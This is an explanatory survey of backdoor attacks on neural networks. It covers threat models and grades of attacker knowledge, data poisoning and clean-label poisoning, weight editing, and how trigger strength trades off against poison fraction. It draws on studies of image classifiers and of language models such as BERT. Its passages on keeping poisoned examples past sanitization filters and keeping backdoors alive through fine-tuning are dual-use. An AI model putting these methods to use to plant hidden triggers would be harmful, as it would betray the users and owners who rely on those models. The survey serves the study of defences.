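# Backdoor attacks by an adversary who knows the data and can change the model's weights

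## Backdoors and how a threat model describes an attacker

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker plants the behaviour before the network goes into use and keeps the trigger secret. On inputs without the trigger, the network performs as its owner expects, so ordinary testing gives the owner no reason to suspect a backdoor. Networks that handle text or sound can also have backdoors, but much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where backdoors are still easiest to understand.

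### A digit classifier with a patch in the corner

Consider a network that classifies handwritten digits. It takes in a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which a computer stores as 784 brightness values, and puts out ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The ten numbers act as probabilities, and the digit with the highest one is the network's answer. In between lie layers of simple computing units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (its bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$ to the sum. For a whole layer $i$ the calculation is

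$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights and $b_i$ the biases. From here on, "weights" covers the biases as well.

The designer chooses the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the function $\phi$. Nobody normally chooses the weights one by one. They come from training, in which an algorithm works through a training set of labelled pictures and adjusts the weights to make the total loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the labels, as small as it can:

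$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training pictures, with label $z_i$. The weights stay fixed after training. Inference is running the trained network on new pictures, and the pictures it receives in use make up the inference set. Because these pictures aren't available in advance, experimenters evaluate the network on a labelled test set held back from training.

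Suppose an attacker wants every digit with a small white patch in the bottom right corner to be classified as a 7. The patch is the trigger, 7 is the target class, and the digit classifier is the target network. If the attack works, the network still classifies a plain 3 as a 3, but classifies the same 3 with the patch as a 7.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors much like this one in networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their smallest trigger was a single bright pixel in that corner. They checked that the corner is always dark in ordinary pictures, so none would set off the backdoor by accident. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. On ordinary pictures, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, which classified 99.5% correctly.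 On pictures with the bright pixel, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

Gu and colleagues suggest thinking of a backdoored network as two networks side by side. One classifies the digit, the other looks only for the trigger, and a last stage overrides the first network whenever the second detects the trigger. An attacker who has to keep the user's architecture cannot add a second network, and must instead find weights that make one network do both jobs. In some of Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers, a few of the first layer's filters (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns) had come to respond specifically to the trigger.

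A backdoor attacker creates a weakness in the network and can therefore pick whatever trigger is convenient, whereas someone who makes adversarial examples has to search for a weakness that is already there. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network gets wrong even though nobody tampered with its training.

### What the attacker has to achieve

Stamping a patch on a picture $x$ has a simple formula, given by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*:

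$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\Delta$ contains the patch's pixel values. Pixels under the patch take these values, and the rest stay unchanged.

The attacker then has two requirements to meet, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write as probabilities. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which ordinary pictures $x$ and their true classes $y$ come, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the picture with the trigger added, $y_t$ the target class and $\tilde f$ the backdoored network. Triggered inputs must go to the target class with high probability:

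$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\tilde f(\mathcal{A}(x)) = y_t\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon_{\text{atk}}, \qquad y \ne y_t$$

And accuracy on ordinary inputs must barely fall:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\tilde f(x) \ne y\right] \le \epsilon + c$$

In these formulas, $\epsilon$ bounds the error rate of the honest network, $c$ is the extra error that the backdoor may cause, and $\epsilon_{\text{atk}}$ is the attack's permitted failure rate. All three are small. How small $c$ must be depends on who checks the network. Gu and colleagues assume a user who measures accuracy on a private set of labelled images and rejects any network that scores below a threshold $a^*$, so the attacker only needs the backdoored network to score at least $a^*$.

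Experimenters measure the two requirements as attack success rate and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the network assigns to the target class. Take a made-up test set of 200 digits, 20 of each, with 7 as the target class:

| What the experimenter counts | Honest network | Backdoored network |
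|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures classified correctly, out of 200 | 196 (98%) | 194 (97%) |
| Triggered pictures classified as 7, true 7s left out, out of 180 | 1 (0.6%) | 171 (95%) |
| Triggered pictures classified as 7, true 7s included, out of 200 | 21 (10.5%) | 191 (95.5%) |

The backdoored network has a clean accuracy of 194/200, or 97%, one percentage point below the honest network's. Its attack success rate is 171/180, or 95%. In the formulas, $c$ is about 0.01 and $\epsilon_{\text{atk}}$ is about 0.05.

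The last row of the table shows the result when the true 7s stay in the count. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves them out. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test set, so it includes them. Including them changes the result by half a percentage point for a strong attack, but raises it from 0.6% to 10.5% for a network with no backdoor. An engineer who has just repaired a network could easily mistake that 10.5% for a surviving backdoor.

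Besides these two things, some attackers want a backdoor that only someone who knows the right trigger can use. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) also measured how often a wrong trigger worked, such as a different pair of glasses shown to a face recognition system, and wanted that figure to be 0%.

### Goal, knowledge and capability, on both sides

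Whether a 95% success rate is a serious concern depends on what the attacker needed to achieve it. Security researchers describe these requirements in a threat model, a list of assumptions about the attacker and the defender. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, groups the assumptions about the attacker into goal, knowledge and capability.

A backdoor attacker's goal is to make the system give wrong answers on chosen inputs while it otherwise keeps working, which the review calls an integrity violation. An attacker who only wanted to break the digit classifier for everyone would be attacking its availability. The attacker's knowledge may include some or all of the training data, the features that describe each input, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. The attacker's capability is what they can alter.

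An attacker may be able to see part of a system without being able to change it, or change it without being able to see it. For example, an engineer may have permission to read a network's weights but not to overwrite them, while a stranger who uploads pictures to a public website may end up changing a training set he has never seen.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the model, and control of the data at testing time. The last matters because, as NIST points out, a backdoor planted through poisoned data is useless until someone puts the trigger into an input. For example, if the digit classifier processes cheques, someone has to get the white patch onto a cheque.

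A threat model should also describe what the defender can examine. Guo and colleagues separate two situations. If the attacker trained the network, the user can examine only the finished network and its inputs. If the attacker only added pictures to the training data, an honest trainer can examine the training set too.

Two papers from November 2026 use very different threat models. In *SCR* (2026), the attacker can alter some contributed training images, and sometimes their labels, but has no control over the model or its training. The defender sees all the training data, controls the training and holds a small set of trusted examples, but doesn't know whether any data was poisoned. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker can read and rewrite all the weights of a publicly downloadable large language model, but cannot access the victim's private training data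 or see the victim's queries. A detector that looks for poisoned training examples may do well in the first case but may find nothing in the second, because the attacker can change the weights without poisoning the training data.

Authors often don't reconcile these differences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence from 2018 to 2025 and found significant inconsistencies in their threat models. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model and another 33% work during training, so the defenders in these papers have quite different things to work with. Detection rates from two of these papers may therefore not be comparable.

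The full-knowledge attacker has the ordinary backdoor goal. This attacker knows the training set, the inference set and the target network, including its weights, and can poison the data by changing the training set or edit the weights directly.

Knowing the inference set is an unusual assumption. *Wild Patterns* does not list it among the things an attacker might know, and even the malicious trainer described by Gu and colleagues never sees the user's validation pictures. Choudhary and colleagues come close to it. Their attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution and can change any weight, but does not know the specific pictures the model will receive.

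Describing the attacker does not determine what the defender has. The defender may see only the network's answers, or every weight. Choudhary and colleagues assume a defender who has all the weights, the data distribution and the general attack algorithm, and lacks only the trigger, the target class and the random choices made during the attack.

### The attackers of 2017

Guo and colleagues date the earliest demonstrations of backdoors in deep networks to 2017. In one of the two scenarios that Gu and colleagues describe, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network outsources the training to a company, which returns the weights. A malicious company may do anything it likes during training, including adding examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings or even setting the returned weights "by hand".

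The three authors allowed the attacker all this, but they planted their backdoors through data. They added pictures containing the trigger, with the attacker's labels, to the training set and retrained the network. They used the same method to make a classifier of US traffic signs that labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the picture included a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

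Gu and colleagues did edit weights once, to strengthen an existing backdoor. A second user had retrained the traffic sign network on Swedish signs, and the backdoor had survived in weakened form, with accuracy at 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. Gu and colleagues went back to the original network and multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful user might well notice.

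Chen and colleagues noted that an insider could change a model's parameters directly, but wrote that this would take "a very strong adversary". They instead studied a much weaker attacker, who does not know the architecture, the weights or the training set and can only add a few training examples. Against a face recognition system with around 600,000 training images, about 50 added examples gave an attack success rate above 90% for triggers such as a pair of sunglasses. Five examples were enough when the attacker wanted the system to misidentify only near-copies of a single photograph.

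So an attacker does not need full knowledge to plant a backdoor. If full knowledge helps, it must help in some other way, such as by letting the attacker leave fewer traces or get past a particular defence.

For some years most researchers studied backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. Guo and colleagues, writing in 2021, left out attacks that change the weights directly, citing their inflexibility and "limited interest". In the same year Hong and colleagues argued the opposite. They observed that the field had assumed an attacker inside the supply chain but had only let that attacker poison data, so they built backdoors by changing the weights directly. By 2025 Abbasi and colleagues listed weight modification beside data poisoning as a standard way to plant a backdoor.

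### Two meanings of "white-box"

The term "white-box" causes confusion in this literature. It means that somebody can see inside the model, but authors disagree about who that is.

In a "white-box attack", the attacker can usually see the model's internals. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), "white-box" instead describes what the defender can see. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honest ones, even with a complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) contrasts this with the black-box case, where the defender can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

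An attack is less alarming if the attacker needs white-box access, because it is harder to carry out. But a backdoor is more alarming if it stays hidden from a defender with white-box access, because the defender could hardly have more access.

| Work | Who has white-box access | What that party sees |
|---|---|---|
| *Wild Patterns* | Attacker | Training data, features, learning algorithm, weights |
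| NIST | Attacker | Everything about the system, training data included |
| Hong and colleagues | Attacker | Architecture and weights, but not always the training data |
| Guo and colleagues | Defender | Weights and the activity of the neurons |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Defender | Model internals, training data or both |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Defender | All the weights |
| Abad and colleagues | Both | Model, training process and training data |

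The term "white-box access" is clearer when it means only being able to see the architecture and the weights, and when each use states whether the attacker or the defender has that access.

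## What the attacker knows about the data and the model

The full-knowledge attacker can use their knowledge of the training set to predict how training will turn out. They can use the inference set to choose a trigger that nobody will set off by accident. Because they also know the network itself, they can calculate what any change to it will do.

### The training set

An attacker who has the training set and knows how the victim trains can test the attack beforehand. They add some images containing the trigger, train a copy of the network, and measure its attack success rate and clean accuracy. If either is too low, they change the images and train again.

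Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, measured part of this advantage on photographs of German traffic signs. Their trigger was a grid of slightly brightened pixels. They put it on pictures of one kind of sign, labelled these as another kind, and added 10,000 of them to a training set of more than 200,000. The average attack success rate was 88% when the pictures came from the training set itself and 51% when they came from a separate part of the same collection.

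The separate part was only about a tenth as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from the effect of the amount of data. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to variety, because a network that doesn't see the grid on many different pictures just memorises the pictures. They also tried a trigger calculated from a substitute network, made of faint changes that already pushed pictures towards the target class. With that trigger the gap was much smaller, 98% against 92%.

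Knowing the training set also helps an attacker hide poisoned examples. Many defenders filter their data before training, discarding examples that lie far from their nearest neighbours or from the average of their class. An attacker with the same data can estimate the cutoffs for these distances and keep the poisoned examples within them.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, did this against five such filters. Their attacker sees the clean training set and the test set, knows the training procedure, and can add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the data. The defender discards the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on what remains. The attacker looks for weights that fit the clean training data well but do badly on the test set, and then for poisoned examples that steer training towards those weights.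 They place these examples close together, so each has near neighbours and some of the filters don't rate it as unusual. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

This attack lowers accuracy but doesn't plant a backdoor, and a backdoor attacker usually needs to know less. Koh and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of leverage to make a classifier worse on everything with 3% of the data. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues planted backdoors without knowing the defender's model. The result still weakens the case for relying on filters to remove a backdoor attacker's poison, because an attacker who knows the clean data can make poisoned examples look normal.

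### The inference set

Suppose the digit classifier will receive a million queries, and the attacker picks a trigger pattern that occurs naturally in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. The backdoor will then fire 1,000 times without any help from the attacker. If the ten digits are equally common and equally likely to contain the pattern, 100 of those inputs really are 7s, and the other 900 will be misclassified as 7s, which somebody might notice. An attacker who knows all million inputs can choose a pattern that appears in none of them.

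*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which concerns networks that classify molecules, gives the general rule. Take an ideal backdoor, which answers $y_t$ whenever the trigger is present and otherwise gives the honest network's answer $f(x)$. Then

$$\Pr[\tilde f(x) \ne y] \le \Pr[f(x) \ne y] + \Pr[x \text{ contains the trigger and } y \ne y_t]$$

The last term is the most that accidental triggers can add to the error rate. In the example it is 900 in a million, or 0.09 percentage points. A defender who tests accuracy on 10,000 pictures would see about nine extra mistakes, too few to notice in the total number of errors. But someone who looked at those nine pictures might well see what they had in common.

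An attacker who has only a sample of ordinary inputs can't be certain of bringing that term to zero. If the pattern's true frequency is $p$, the chance of not finding it in 1,000 inputs is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.003. So a search of 1,000 inputs that doesn't find the pattern is still consistent with as many as about 3,000 accidental activations in a million queries.

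One in a thousand is a realistic rate for a trigger to fire on ordinary requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used combinations of words as triggers for language models and tested the backdoored models on 5,000 ordinary requests. One-word triggers fired on about 1% of the requests and five-word triggers on about 0.1%.

A trained network may also respond to things that resemble the trigger, so searching the inputs for the exact pattern isn't enough. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects as triggers for face recognition. More than half of the 26 accessories tested set off a bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, but when the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, only one of 15 other pairs ever set it off. The difference came from three people in the clean training data who wore ordinary glasses. After the researchers removed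 them and retrained the network, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

An attacker who has both the network and the inputs can run every input through the backdoored network and count the wrong answers. An attacker who knows less has to leave a margin between the trigger and patterns in the ordinary data. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) considered triggers such as mud and traffic cones, and kept only those whose measured visual similarity to patterns in the original road images was low enough.

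### Seeing inputs and changing them

An attacker may know which inputs will arrive without being able to change them. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework that separately lists the features of an input that an attacker can read and those the attacker can write. For instance, a watermark may stop an attacker from altering part of an image that they can see.

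An attacker who knows the inputs can get round this by choosing a trigger that already appears in the inputs they want to affect. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) backdoored a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, using the names of five technology companies as triggers. A customer who names one of these companies in a complaint would activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 92%.

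Such an attacker may not need a leak to know the relevant inputs. Koh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from a certain website. That person chose the website and can read its pages, while the defender doesn't know which website to watch.

### The target network

An attacker who has the architecture and the weights can change any of the weights, run the network on any input, and see the exact result. They can also calculate gradients, which show how much a small change to each weight would change an output. If they also have the inference set, they can measure the exact attack success rate and clean accuracy on it before the victim uses the network.

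*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks the attacker who knows both the training data and the network highest, because this attacker can simulate the whole system. The lower ranks go to attackers who know only the network, who have only similar training data, who can only submit queries, and who can only collect examples of inputs and outputs. The ranking covers attacks on finished networks, not backdoors, but an attacker who knows the data and the network can simulate the whole system in both cases.

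An attacker who poisons data acts before the victim trains the network, when the final weights do not yet exist. At that point, the attacker can know only the architecture and the training procedure about the network. An attacker who edits weights can see the trained values.

Liao and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the victim already has a trained network and updates it with new data. They used their calculated trigger and varied how many poisoned pictures went into each batch of 128:

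| What the attacker knows | Success with 10 poisoned pictures per batch | Success with 4 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and network | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Training data only | 91.5% | 86.4% |
| Network only | 95.2% | 84.9% |
| Neither | 93.1% | 85.1% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that knowing the existing network makes little difference. That's fair for ten poisoned pictures per batch. With four, the attacker who knew both the data and the network did about eight points better than the rest, so full knowledge helped here by letting the attacker use less poison.

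### Exact data and similar data

In practice, an attacker is much more likely to have data similar to the victim's than the victim's own data. Kurita and colleagues compared the two cases. In their scenario, victims download the language model BERT and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own examples. The attacker alters the weights before the download, and the backdoor must survive the fine-tuning.

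Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs go to the target class, and $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ the loss that the victim minimises. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{T}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this quantity is positive, and each step of fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore looks for weights at which the gradients don't conflict. The victim's gradient depends on the victim's data, so an attacker who has that data can calculate it, and an attacker who doesn't must estimate it from a substitute, or proxy, dataset.

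The table shows the results for their strongest method. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxic language and spam. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores.

| Task | Honest model's clean score | Victim's own data: success / clean score | Proxy data: success / clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.9 | 100% / 92.3 | 100% / 92.2 to 92.4 |
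| Toxic language | 80.2 | 100% / 79.3 | 96.7% to 100% / 80.7 to 80.9 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 57.8% / 98.8 | 60.5% / 68.8 |
| Sentiment, with more aggressive fine-tuning | 90.9 | 63.1% / 90.7 | 50.0% to 55.8% / 90.1 to 91.6 |

A proxy dataset worked almost as well as the victim's own data for sentiment and toxic language detection. For spam detection, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the score on clean inputs fell from 98.8 to 68.8 with the proxy, too low for any user to keep the filter. The victim's data therefore mattered for spam because it let the attacker keep the backdoor hidden.

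Plain training on poisoned examples, a cruder method, depended more on which proxy dataset the attacker used. On the sentiment task, it reached 100% with the victim's data and with Yelp or Amazon reviews, but only 14.5% with IMDb reviews.

### Using the training data without altering anything

An attacker who knows the training data may not have to plant a backdoor. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CleanSheet, an attack that changes neither the data nor the network. The attacker trains several substitute networks on the known data, searches for a single pattern that makes all of them answer with the target class, and adds that pattern to inputs for the victim's network. This works because networks that learn from the same data come to rely on similar features. For example, a network that recognises elephants by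 their ears and trunks will tend to answer "elephant" when a pattern contains enough of those features.

An attacker with the complete training data achieved an average attack success rate of 98.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 91.8% on German traffic signs. Also having access to the target network raised the attacker's success rate from 53.8% to 98.6% against one classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

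Ge and colleagues also varied how much data the attacker and the victim shared. When the two had separate halves of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it succeeded 76% of the time with separate halves and 98% when most of the data overlapped. The results in between were erratic, and one pairing with some overlap gave only 39%. The results suggest that knowing the data's distribution is often enough, and that having the victim's exact data helps more on harder tasks.

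CleanSheet exploits a weakness that was already in the network, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. A pattern that sends every input to one class is therefore not necessarily evidence of tampering. The attacker can't choose the trigger freely, because it has to contain features of the target class. Fine-tuning on clean data, a common way to remove backdoors, left the attack's success rate at 88% to 92% on eight CIFAR-10 networks.

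### Published grades of knowledge

Researchers have sorted attackers by knowledge in several ways. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the loss it minimises, and the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks either the training data or the learning algorithm and uses a surrogate in its place.

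Liao and colleagues use the terms full, partial and minimal knowledge. Their example of an attacker with full knowledge is a dishonest cloud company that trains a customer's network. They consider partial knowledge more realistic, because many datasets and trained networks are public.

| Attacker | Training set | Network | Inference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | Exact | Learning algorithm and weights | Not listed |
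| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Similar data | Learning algorithm; estimated weights | Not listed |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Exact | A substitute | Not listed |
| Full knowledge (Liao and colleagues) | Exact | Exact | Not listed |
| Partial knowledge | Exact, or similar data | A substitute, or exact | Not listed |
| Minimal knowledge | Similar data | A substitute | Not listed |
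| Koh and colleagues | Exact | Training procedure | Exact test set |
| Full-knowledge attacker | Exact | Architecture and weights | Exact |

The full-knowledge attacker combines assumptions from several papers. Attackers in the top grades normally know the training data and the network. The assumption that the attacker also knows the test set comes from work such as that of Koh and colleagues, who weren't studying backdoors. The ability to edit weights comes from Guo and colleagues, who describe a dishonest trainer who knows every detail of the training and may change the weights afterwards.

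Real attackers often fall between the grades. NIST uses "gray-box" for the middle range, which includes an attacker who knows the weights but not the training data, and one who knows the architecture but not the weights. The attacker in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) can rewrite the entire training set but knows neither the architecture nor the loss. A single scale from "minimal" to "full" can't describe this combination.

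### What the attacker may still lack

Even an attacker who knows the training set, the inference set and the network may not know the defender's random choices. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. If the defender makes those choices in secret after the attacker has acted, the attacker can rehearse the training to find a likely outcome but not the exact one. If the defender tests the network on random inputs chosen in the same way, the attacker can likewise predict only a likely result.

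The attacker may also be unable to control what happens to the network later. In the last row of the table from Kurita and colleagues, the attacker had the victim's exact data, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 63% when the victim fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches. The accuracy of the model without the backdoor also fell, by two points. Liao and colleagues note that a backdoor gradually disappears if the attacker stops adding poisoned data and the owner keeps updating the network with clean data.

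Small errors about the training procedure can also weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues designed attacks for one strength of regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, and then had the defender train with a tenth of that strength. One attack still caused 22% test error on Enron, but the error from another fell below 10%. When the defender switched to a different loss function, a filter that discards badly fitting examples became much more effective against all the attacks.

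Someone who contributes training examples may not control their labels. Suciu and colleagues describe a malware author who gets a program into a malware detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it as malicious.

Knowledge of the inference set also goes out of date. An attacker who has checked a million expected inputs can't be certain about the next one, unless the system handles a fixed batch of inputs collected in advance.

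## Planting a backdoor by poisoning the training data

An attacker who poisons data changes some of the training examples without modifying the network directly, and the victim's own training then produces the backdoor.

### How training picks up the trigger

In the case of the digit classifier, the attacker takes a few hundred training pictures of other digits, adds the white patch to each and changes their labels to 7. Let $D_b$ be the pictures the attacker leaves alone and $D_m$ the ones they alter. Training now minimises

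$$\sum_{(x,z)\in D_b}\mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x),z\right)+\sum_{x\in D_m}\mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(\mathcal{A}(x)),y_t\right)$$

The left-hand sum is the owner's task, and the right-hand sum is the attacker's requirement that triggered inputs be classified as the target class. The training algorithm treats both sums the same way, so it optimizes both.

A network doesn't have to memorise the poisoned pictures one at a time to lower the right-hand sum. All of them contain the patch and ordinary pictures don't, so a few neurons that respond to the patch will lower the loss on all of them at once. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* shows that this happens early in training. The researchers added a two-layer path to an image classifier, alongside its normal deep one. During the first few passes through the data, the short path had a higher attack success rate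 and a lower clean accuracy than the deep path. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, so it is easier to learn than how to tell cats from dogs.

Clean accuracy barely changes because ordinary pictures don't contain the patch, and neurons that respond only to the patch have almost no effect on how the model classifies them. The same researchers measured a clean accuracy of 90.5% with a tenth of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the method of Gu and colleagues, against 91.2% without poison. The attack success rate was 99.9%. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from training on fewer correctly labelled pictures.

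Classifiers simpler than deep networks can also learn triggers from poisoned data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 97% to 100% for these classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The largest drop on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its data poisoned.

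### Clean-label poisoning

If an attacker relabels the poisoned pictures, anyone who looks at them will see a 3 labelled as a 7. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a hateful tweet labelled "no hate speech". A clean-label attacker avoids wrong labels by altering only examples whose labels stay correct, usually ones that already belong to the target class.

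In the digit example, this attacker would put the patch on real 7s. That works less well, because the network can already recognise a 7 from its shape and so learns to rely less on the patch. Clean-label attackers therefore have to make the trigger more useful for classifying the picture than its real content, or influence the training less directly.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, took the indirect way, and their trigger appears nowhere in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to some training images, chosen so that a training step that fits those images also moves the weights towards the backdoor. Let $\mathcal{L}_{train}$ be the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ the loss that is low when triggered images go to the target class. The attacker minimises

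$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Gradients depend on the network, so an attacker who can't see the victim's network has to calculate them on a substitute. Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and compared several substitutes:

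| Substitute network | Success against ResNet-18 | Against MobileNet-V2 | Against VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim's | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18 | see row above | 29% | 32% |
| Several networks, victim's architecture left out | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Several networks, victim's architecture included | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Knowing the victim's architecture raised the success rate by more than 40 percentage points against MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, compared with guessing a single wrong architecture, even though the attacker never knew the victim's random starting weights. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can recover part of the difference by using several substitutes. The success rate after a wrong guess also depends on which architecture the attacker guesses and which one the victim uses. Changes calculated on VGG11 worked 57% of the time against ResNet-18.

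Later attacks need less knowledge. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), the attack success rate mostly stayed above 70% when the attacker's substitute model differed from the victim's network. *Checkerboard* (2026) requires neither the data nor a model. Its trigger is a faint pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels, which the researchers derived from the assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. Poisoning twenty CIFAR-10 images gave an attack success rate of 95.7%.

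Clean-label poisoning therefore doesn't require knowledge of the target network. That knowledge lets the attacker choose the trigger, because the method of Souri and colleagues works with any patch, while the *Checkerboard* attacker has to use the checkerboard.

### How strong the trigger must be

An attacker can make poisoned data harder to notice by using fewer poisoned examples or a fainter trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026) work out the tradeoff between the two in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*. They define the attacker's budget curve as the smallest trigger strength $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each poison fraction $\pi$.

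Their model has two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each point a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$ (the trigger), and gives it the other class's label. If the classes are equally large, $\pi=1\%$ means that 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned. The network is a single neuron:

$$f(x)=w^{T}x+\frac{\beta}{2}\left(u^{T}x\right)^2+c$$

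The sign of $f(x)$ determines the class. The direction $u$ is a feature that the neuron can learn, and $\beta$ is its weight on the square of that feature.

Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero and the classifier is linear. Poison then tilts the weights $w$ towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along that same direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the attack equally successful, the attacker must hold $\pi\alpha^2$ constant, which gives

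$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}$$

With feature learning, $u$ lines up with the trigger, and the poison itself makes $\beta$ non-zero, with a size proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. For a triggered input the squared feature is itself about $\alpha^2$, so the score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. Holding that constant gives

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}$$

Suppose an attacker's trigger has strength 1 when 1% of the class is poisoned. With less poison, the same success rate requires:

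| Poison fraction | Trigger strength without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.2 |

So an attacker who poisons 100 times less data needs a trigger 10 times stronger if the network's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times stronger if the network learns them. A defender who assumes fixed features will overestimate how visible the trigger has to be when little of the data is poisoned.

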